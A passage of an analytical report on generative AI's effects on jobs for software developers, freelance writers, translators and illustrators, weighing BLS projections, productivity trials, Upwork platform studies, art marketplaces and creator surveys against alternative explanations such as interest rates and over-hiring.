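Developer employment can rise while hiring falls, because the number of developers also depends on how many leave, and fewer leave when there are few jobs to move to. Kaymak's unemployment figures are consistent with this, since exposed workers are taking longer to find jobs but not losing them any faster. A hiring slump mainly hurts developers who are looking for their first or next job.

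The evidence from other countries is mixed. Since January 2025, software jobs have grown as a share of all postings in most of the large economies Indeed Hiring Lab follows, but not in Germany or France. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that English-speaking countries may have adopted agents sooner. German companies can buy the same agents as American ones, so if agents create demand for developers, they evidently don't do so everywhere at once. Software's share can also rise because other postings are declining, as they were in the United States.

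### What BLS expects by 2035

BLS projects that the number of developers will grow by 10 per cent from 2025 to 2035, or 174,700 jobs. For programmers it projects a fall of 7.3 per cent, according to Wagedex, a site that republishes BLS data. Earlier editions were much more optimistic about developers:

| Decade | Programmers | Developers | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | −9.6% | +17.9% | +4.0% |
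| 2024–34 | −6% | +15.8% | +3% |
| 2025–35 | −7.3% | +10% | +3.5% |

In two years the expected gain for developers shrank from 303,700 jobs to 174,700, although the outlook for the whole economy hardly moved.

BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* attributes growth to new software for AI, robotics and connected devices, more spending on security, and the increasing number of products that contain software. For programmers, BLS's previous edition cited the automation of repetitive coding, including by AI, and the shift of skilled tasks to developers. In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), Machovec, Rieley and Rolen wrote that AI suits developers' tasks well, but that cheaper software may also raise demand. They saw "no clear evidence" that the productivity gains would outweigh the demand.

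That projection assumes that demand is elastic. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, which may already be wrong, and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. If technology advances much faster, BLS says, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

Its caution about earlier technologies has had mixed results. In the 2010s it made no allowance for self-driving lorries, and the number of lorry drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. It projected that digital cameras would reduce photograph-processing jobs by 23.6 per cent from 2004 to 2014, but those jobs fell by 67 per cent.

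The projections are not an independent test of exposure scores either, because BLS used the scores of Felten and colleagues, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to decide which occupations to examine for effects of AI. The scores did not determine the projections, though. TechInformed points out that BLS projects employment growth of nearly 4 per cent for web developers and a loss of 5 per cent for customer service representatives, although both are in the "very high" exposure category.

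### How much faster programmers work

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

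The trial is outdated as a measure of AI because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which today's agents far surpass. Its finding about self-assessment is still more relevant. In any survey, programmers' estimates of how much time AI saves them could be wrong by a similar margin, and they could even be wrong about whether it saves time at all.

METR began repeating the experiment in late 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished about 18 per cent sooner with AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent sooner to 9 per cent later. New recruits finished 4 per cent sooner, and the margin of error again included zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the tasks on which AI helps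 most were the most likely to be missing. Such trials become harder to run as the tools improve, because they need people who are willing to work without AI.

Even the 18 per cent saving is far below the 50 per cent that the 2023 rubric requires. The tasks would not count as exposed on those results, although raters have generally put writing and correcting code among the most exposed work. One difference is that the rubric applies to a worker of average expertise, while these developers were experts in their own projects and had less to gain from help.

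Companies report much larger changes. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The code contributed per engineer each day was over 45 times the 2024 level.

The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the share of a programmer's job that it does. Suppose writing code takes 30 per cent of a programmer's week, and the rest goes on working out what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to colleagues. If AI writes 90 per cent of the code, it takes over at most 27 per cent of the week's work. If checking that code then adds 10 per cent of the week, the programmer saves 17 per cent and can produce about 20 per cent more in the same time.

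The share of code written by AI can pass 90 per cent without people writing less than before, if AI adds code nobody would have written otherwise, such as extra tests and small internal tools. For example, if an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and the total per engineer is now 4,500, an engineer who writes a tenth of that, 450 lines, is writing more than before. In practice, Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing line by line. The extra lines do not necessarily mean more useful software, particularly since agents tend to write wordier code than people.

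Anthropic has also estimated how much of the work Claude leads, which is closer to a share of the job. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and research is a different job from ordinary programming. Still, the gap between 26 and 90 per cent gives some idea of how much work lies outside the code, and the rise since February shows how quickly that work can shrink.

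### Getting a first job

The recovery in postings has mostly been for experienced people. Senior roles account for 71 per cent of the increase in US software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title account for 37 per cent, with some overlap. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47 per cent of software postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April. Knowing AI tools is becoming an ordinary requirement, so a mention of AI is little evidence that a job is new.

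Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) contrasts the 15 per cent rise in listings with a 20 per cent fall in employment among young developers, a decline that also appears in ADP's payroll records. Young developers may not benefit even if BLS's projection of 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers proves correct. Growth accounts for only about 18,500 of these openings. The rest come from people who retire or change occupation, and employers can fill those vacancies with experienced developers, or leave them unfilled if an AI agent can do the work.

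Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Business Standard reports these National Student Clearinghouse figures in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). The undergraduate programmes lost 18 per cent of their students over two years, so the decline has steepened from about 7 per cent in the first year. Graduate programmes lost 27 per cent, though visa rules may explain part of that loss because many of their students come from abroad.

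Most undergraduates stay for about four years, so a 12 per cent fall in enrolment in one year implies a much larger fall in new entrants, or many students switching to other subjects. The fall is evidence of what students expect, and press coverage of AI shapes those expectations. It cannot have caused the low number of young developers in work today, because students who began in 2026 will mostly graduate around 2030. If demand for software has kept growing by then, employers could have too few people to train.

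### Interest rates, tax and over-hiring

Three events of 2021 and 2022 would have hurt programmers' job prospects even if nobody had released a chatbot.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* compared technology hiring since the pandemic with hiring in banking and finance, which had the second-largest boom. It found that no other industry expanded and then cut back its hiring as sharply as technology. An Indeed economist quoted by CIO Dive blames part of the weak hiring on overstaffing. Overstaffing probably explains much of the drop from 239,000 hires, since 2022 was an abnormal year. It explains less well why postings are still 27.5 per cent below their level in February 2020, before the boom, unless companies still had surplus staff four years after it ended.

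Software companies often spend for years on products before they earn money, so the rise in borrowing costs from March 2022 hurt them badly. Its timing fits the fall in job postings, and postings rebounded shortly after the first rate cuts in late 2024. But hires kept falling after the cuts, and cheaper credit does not obviously favour senior developers over juniors.

The tax change could hurt a young company badly. Suppose a start-up took in $1 million and spent all of it on developers' salaries. It made no profit, but under the 2022 rule it could deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, so it owed 21 per cent federal tax on $900,000, or $189,000. The company got the remaining deductions in later years, so a large, stable employer lost much less. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025. The rule may have held back hiring at small firms for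 three years, but postings had started to recover before then.

| Explanation | What it could explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 | Much of the fall in hiring from its peak | Postings well below those of early 2020 |
| Borrowing costs | The fall in postings from 2022, and perhaps some of the rebound | Hires still falling after rate cuts; the preference for seniors |
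| Tax on research spending | Some lost hiring at young firms from 2022 to 2025 | The split between programmers and developers |
| Relabelling and older automation | Most or all of the fall in programmers | The growth in developers; the lack of junior jobs |
| Growing demand for software | More developers despite high exposure | The halving of hires |
| AI | The preference for seniors, and some of the weak hiring since 2024 | Declines that began before late 2022 |

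Of the changes in programming jobs, AI most plausibly explains the preference for senior developers, because agents do the kind of work that employers used to give to beginners. However, cautious employers with little money to spend might also choose experience. The case for AI is weakest for the 40 per cent fall in the number of programmers, even though that figure seems to fit it best. Relabelling and a decline that began around 2000 could account for most of the fall.

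## What has happened to writers and designers

Writers and designers are more likely than programmers to work for themselves, so official counts of employees miss many of them. The most detailed evidence comes from online platforms such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and hire freelancers. Platform records show changes within months, and studies that use them often cover writing, design and programming together. The records include little about novelists or illustrators who work long-term for one publisher, because they rarely find work on platforms.

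### Freelancers after ChatGPT and the first image generators

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compares freelancers in highly affected occupations with those in less affected ones, before and after the release of ChatGPT. It makes the same comparison for the 2022 image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers offering writing services had 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 per cent less, according to a review of the research, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Earnings fell by more than the number of jobs, so the average job must have paid roughly 3 per cent less. The same researchers write in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that the losses were especially pronounced among experienced freelancers.

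*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Hannane, Demirci and Zhu, 2025) counted the jobs that clients posted, not the work that freelancers got. It covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily automate had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for more manual work. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* gives separate figures for writing and software, and a summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) gives one for image creation.

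*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) grouped freelance work by skill and compared demand for each group with the trend it would have followed without ChatGPT. Total demand rose after ChatGPT's release, but the increase came only from skills that AI complemented or did not affect.

| Study | Measure | Writing | Images | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
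| Hui and colleagues | Monthly jobs and earnings per freelancer | 2% fewer jobs, 5% lower earnings | Similar losses | – |
| Hannane and colleagues | Job posts, relative to manual work | 30% fewer | 17% fewer | 21% fewer for software and web work |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Demand, relative to trend | 20–50% lower, including translation | – | 24% higher for machine learning; nearly tripled for AI chatbots |

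The first two rows can both be true, because clients can post a fifth fewer jobs without each freelancer losing a fifth of their work. Many posts never lead to a hire, and when some freelancers leave, the rest compete with fewer people. If 100 writers share 100 jobs, and a year later 85 writers share 79, the number of jobs has fallen by 21 per cent but each remaining writer has only 7 per cent less work. Another study in the 2025 review found that jobs and active freelancers both declined in writing and translation, and that jobs declined faster.

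Hannane and colleagues used a comparison group of manual jobs that included data and office work, video and audio. That was reasonable in 2023, but people now use AI heavily for data entry and can generate video from a description. If someone repeated the study today with the same comparison group, AI would probably have reduced demand in both groups, so the estimate of its effect would be too small.

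The early results for programmers are mixed. Job posts for software work fell, yet one study in the review found that web developers completed more jobs and earned more after ChatGPT's release, while translators completed fewer and earned less. One explanation is that clients stopped posting the simplest jobs. Hannane and colleagues found that the remaining automation-prone jobs were more complex and better paid, so a developer who could do them might earn more even as the number of posts fell.

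Upwork's own figures fit that account. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that by mid-2025, freelancers in jobs where coding was at least a quarter of the work earned 11 per cent more for the same jobs than in November 2022. American consumer prices rose by about 8 per cent over that time, so most of the gain was inflation.

### Which early results still hold

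These studies measured the effects of early chatbots and of image generators that could not render text correctly. Newer data suggest that the fall in writing work outlasted the initial reaction to a new product. According to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork job posts in 2025. Posts had fallen in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32 per cent in writing, 27 per cent in IT and networking, and 20 per cent in translation.

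Unlike the earlier estimates, these counts have no comparison group, and Upwork has problems besides AI. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that the company cut its forecast of 2026 revenue from $760–790 million to $730–750 million. The new forecast assumes faster automation by AI and no improvement in the labour market. Changes to Google search are also sending Upwork fewer new clients. Having fewer clients would reduce posts in every category, whether or not AI could do the work.

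The gap between writing and technical work is more informative than either figure alone, because the platform's general problems affect both. The gap was about 10 percentage points in the first months after ChatGPT's release and about 5 in the 2025 counts. Coding agents spread in 2025 and may have reduced freelance programmers' advantage, but the evidence is weak because the categories do not match exactly.

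Beginners have lost more work than others. Huxiu reports that entry-level jobs fell from nearly 15 per cent of Upwork posts in 2024 to under 9 per cent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 their number fell by another 29.3 per cent, while the whole market fell by 19.1 per cent. Because so few posts are entry-level, posts for more experienced workers must also have fallen, by about 18 per cent.

### When clients pay less attention to skill

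The early finding that a good record did not protect freelancers now has better support. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They wanted to know whether clients still choose people for their skills, and tested it in four steps:

1. A language model turned the text of each profile into a list of numbers. This let the researchers use everything in it without deciding in advance which qualifications mattered.
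2. A statistical model used the profile, past ratings and posted hourly rate to predict how many contracts each person would get in a quarter.
3. The researchers split each prediction between its ingredients with Shapley values, which credit each piece of information with its average contribution to the prediction.
4. They compared how those contributions changed after ChatGPT in more and less exposed types of work, using the direct exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

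In the most exposed categories, information about freelancers' skill, experience and reputation became about 7.8 per cent less important relative to unexposed categories, while price became about 1.1 per cent more important. Work also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and those with strong profiles lost part of their advantage. The effects were largest near the end of the period, so the market was probably still adjusting.

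SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), a blog post about the study, puts the fall in demand in exposed categories at about 7 per cent. Its title goes too far, because a designer with an excellent portfolio still has an advantage, though a smaller one, over a designer with a poor portfolio. If skill signals accounted for 80 points out of 100 in a client's choice, a 7.8 per cent fall would leave about 74.

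Clients may also trust profiles less because AI can write an impressive one for anybody. That would explain why a polished self-description matters less, but it would not explain why past clients' ratings might lose value, since a freelancer can't rewrite those. The researchers had most of the profile information only as of March 2026. This probably works against their result, since a current profile should predict recent work better than work from 2021.

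These results probably understate the damage, for two reasons. The sample leaves out anyone who had closed their account by March 2026, and those people may well have lost the most work. The direct exposure scores also exclude image work, so illustrators may be counted among the less exposed freelancers even if they lost half their commissions to Midjourney, which would narrow the measured gap between more and less exposed freelancers.

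UCLA Anderson Review, the business school's own magazine, suggests that the implications extend to employees. They may, though less strongly, because an employer that has watched a designer work for five years doesn't have to judge them by a profile.

### New freelance work that involves AI

*Work at the Frontier*, a joint study published by OpenAI and Upwork in November 2026, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting, that clients are combining skills in new ways, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports the numbers. Among posts in the same line of work and the same month, those related to AI had fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than the others, but the hourly rates that clients offered were only 1.5 per cent higher. Freelancers hired by the hour worked about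 41 per cent more hours on the AI-related projects in the first 90 days.

The extra money is therefore mostly payment for extra work. These are also only associations, so AI may not be the cause. A client who mentions AI in a post may be a larger company with a larger project, and would have had a larger budget anyway.

Like OpenAI, Upwork benefits from a hopeful reading of the figures, because it takes a share of what freelancers earn. The two firms are also business partners. In April, Upwork launched an app inside ChatGPT that lets businesses find freelancers and draft job posts (Upwork, 2026), and OpenAI's *Upwork puts AI to work, uniting team members, operations and product development* calls Upwork an "OpenAI shop". These interests don't make the figures wrong, but the choice to lead with budgets instead of hourly rates deserves some suspicion.

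Huxiu reports that, in Upwork's results for early 2026, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in a year, while the average income per contract fell by 13 per cent. Total spending on these contracts therefore rose by about 65 per cent (1.9 × 0.87 = 1.65), but a freelancer who did the same number of them as a year earlier would, on average, have earned less.

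AI has also created work for people who clean up its output. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites the Guardian's finding that listings for this work had risen by 87 per cent. Freelancers said clients offered low fees for it. A client who already has a draft may expect to pay only for light editing, even when the text needs a complete rewrite.

### Marketplaces for pictures

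Illustrators also sell commissions and stock images through marketplaces. The number of pictures on offer there, the amount buyers spend and the amount human artists earn are easy to confuse.

In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied a Chinese platform where people commission art. A powerful image generator that was especially good at anime leaked unexpectedly in 2022, so they compared anime with other genres. They report a 64 per cent fall in average prices, a 121 per cent rise in orders and a 56 per cent rise in revenue.

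Those figures fit together if they are changes in logarithms, which can be added (−0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57). They can't be ordinary percentages, because 0.36 × 2.21 is 0.80, which would mean that revenue fell. Read as logarithms, they show that prices roughly halved, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about three-quarters. Demand for anime commissions was evidently elastic enough for spending to grow.

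Whether artists were better off depended on how they worked. An artist who used the generator to finish a picture in a quarter of the time could halve the price and still earn twice as much per hour. Those who still drew by hand had to match that price, and earn half as much per hour, or lose the commission. The platform's revenue includes sales by both groups and by newcomers who could not have drawn the pictures themselves.

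Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a marketplace for ready-made creative goods. They compared production, the entry of new sellers, quality, variety and sales in markets before and after AI content arrived. AI images competed directly with other images and crowded out their production, but the quality and variety of goods on offer rose, so buyers gained. These measures don't include artists' incomes, and human makers' share of sales can shrink while total sales grow.

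A marketplace that admits AI images can truthfully report rising sales without mentioning that human artists are selling less. In a hypothetical marketplace, people upload 1,000 pictures a month and sell 1,000 downloads. After it admits AI images, it receives 3,000 new pictures a month and sells 1,400 downloads, 600 of them of human work. Total sales have risen by 40 per cent, while human artists' sales have fallen by 40 per cent.

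Stock photographs and illustrations are among the easiest visual work to replace because each has to satisfy many buyers who have never spoken to its maker. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that if audiences value human-made work, reliable proof of where a picture came from becomes economically important. Without such proof, a buyer who would pay extra for a human illustration cannot tell which one to choose.

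### Employees and official figures

Official data suggest less disruption. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, which Makridis summarises, compares more and less exposed artistic occupations in the United States from 2017 to 2024. American arts statistics usually count designers and authors as artists. The study combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers with the American Community Survey, which asks people about their own work and includes the self-employed.

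Makridis found little evidence that exposure reduced earnings through 2023. Most estimates were close to zero, and a few were slightly positive. The evidence on employment was more mixed.

The study is useful evidence against a sudden collapse in pay, but it covers only about the first year of ChatGPT, and its exposure index leaves out image generators. Because it compares artists with other artists, it would not show a loss that affected all of them equally.

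Average pay may also not show a fall in earnings if the people affected leave the occupation. Suppose ten freelance illustrators earn $40,000 each, and the four who depend on small jobs lose most of their work and become teachers. The government survey now covers only the six remaining illustrators, who still earn $40,000, so average pay is unchanged even though four people can no longer make a living from illustration.

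Employees have some protection that freelancers lack. A freelancer's client can stop posting jobs, while a company that wants less copywriting from its staff has to dismiss someone or wait for them to leave. Staff also tend to do a mixture of work, so a designer who needs less time for social media pictures can spend the time saved on packaging or on briefing an outside printer. The employer may still save money by not replacing the next designer who resigns.

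The official employer counts lag too far behind to show whether technical writers, editors or web designers have lost work to the much stronger models of the past year.

### What authors, translators and illustrators report

Surveys can reach people who are missing from both platform data and employer records. The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, asked its members about AI in January 2024, and about 800 replied. Of the translators, 36 per cent said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43 per cent said it had reduced the value of their income. The figures for illustrators were 26 and 37 per cent.

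In both trades, more people reported a drop in income than reported losing work. If they answered both questions accurately, some had kept their clients but were earning less from them, which a count of jobs would not show. But only a small minority of the union's more than 12,000 members replied. People who had lost work had more reason to answer, so the true shares could be considerably lower.

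In a University of Cambridge survey published in November 2025, 39 per cent of 258 published British novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, and about half thought it likely to replace their work entirely. Many novelists depend on copywriting, journalism or teaching for income, so some may have lost earnings from that work rather than from their books.

Respondents also have to guess the cause, so surveys are better evidence of how many people have less work than of why they have less. An illustrator who stops getting work from a regular magazine client may blame AI when the magazine has cut its budget, or blame budget cuts when the art director has started using Midjourney.

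*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 platform freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 11 in design and media, 10 used AI and 7 said it was replacing work. Of the 9 in marketing and writing, 6 used AI and 4 said it was replacing work. Many of those who used AI also said it was replacing work. One graphic designer said that a logo that used to take three to five days now took AI at most 15 minutes, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result.

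Thirty interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, but they help explain why adopting AI often fails to protect a freelancer's income. The first designer to make a logo in 15 minutes can keep charging the old price, but once ten competitors can do the same, clients expect to pay for only 15 minutes of work.

### Contracts and compensation

A union contract can preserve fees for the work it covers. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement barred Hollywood studios from treating AI text as source material, so they could not give a screenwriter an AI draft and pay the lower rate for a rewrite. It also barred them from requiring writers to use AI. It did not require studios to order more scripts, and freelance copywriters and illustrators have no comparable agreement with their clients.

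Some authors have received money for the use of their books in AI development. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, before legal fees. Authors often share the payment with their publishers. For a writer who has lost $10,000 a year in commissions, the full $3,000 would replace less than four months of that income. The payments go to people whose books were in the pirated collections, who are not necessarily the people losing work.

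### Short standard jobs and long relationships

The clearest divide within both trades is between small, standard jobs and work for a client who needs a particular person. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, demand for writing and translation fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks. According to Huxiu, Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hitting contracts worth $500 or less. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* lists translation, basic copywriting and simple graphic design among the worst affected, but reports that some other freelancers are doing better than ever.

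A small job is easy to hand to AI because the client has already written down what they want and a mistake will do little harm. In a rebranding, the client usually hasn't written this down, and a mistake is usually more serious.

Long relationships partly protect freelancers because they know their clients. But a client can keep a designer for the annual report and make the invitations in-house, paying the designer half as much as before. Many freelancers also first meet clients through small jobs that later lead to larger ones. If there are fewer small jobs, even a freelancer who is fully booked today may find it harder to replace a client who retires.

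The data sources would record the same loss of income differently. In an invented example, a freelance copywriter earns $30,000 a year from a manufacturer, $20,000 from an advertising agency and $10,000 from small jobs on Upwork. The Upwork jobs disappear. The agency sends as many pieces as before but supplies an AI draft with each, calls the work editing and pays a quarter less. The manufacturer's work and pay stay the same. The copywriter's annual income falls from $60,000 to $45,000, a loss of 25 per cent.

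A study of Upwork would find the missing $10,000 but not the agency's lower fees. A count of employees would show no change, because the copywriter was never on a payroll. The American Community Survey could record the lower income, but not the reason for it, and only if the copywriter were in its sample. A union survey would capture both the loss and the suspected cause if the copywriter belonged to the union and answered. If the manufacturer had planned a new brochure and its marketing manager then made it with AI, even the copywriter would not know about the lost job.
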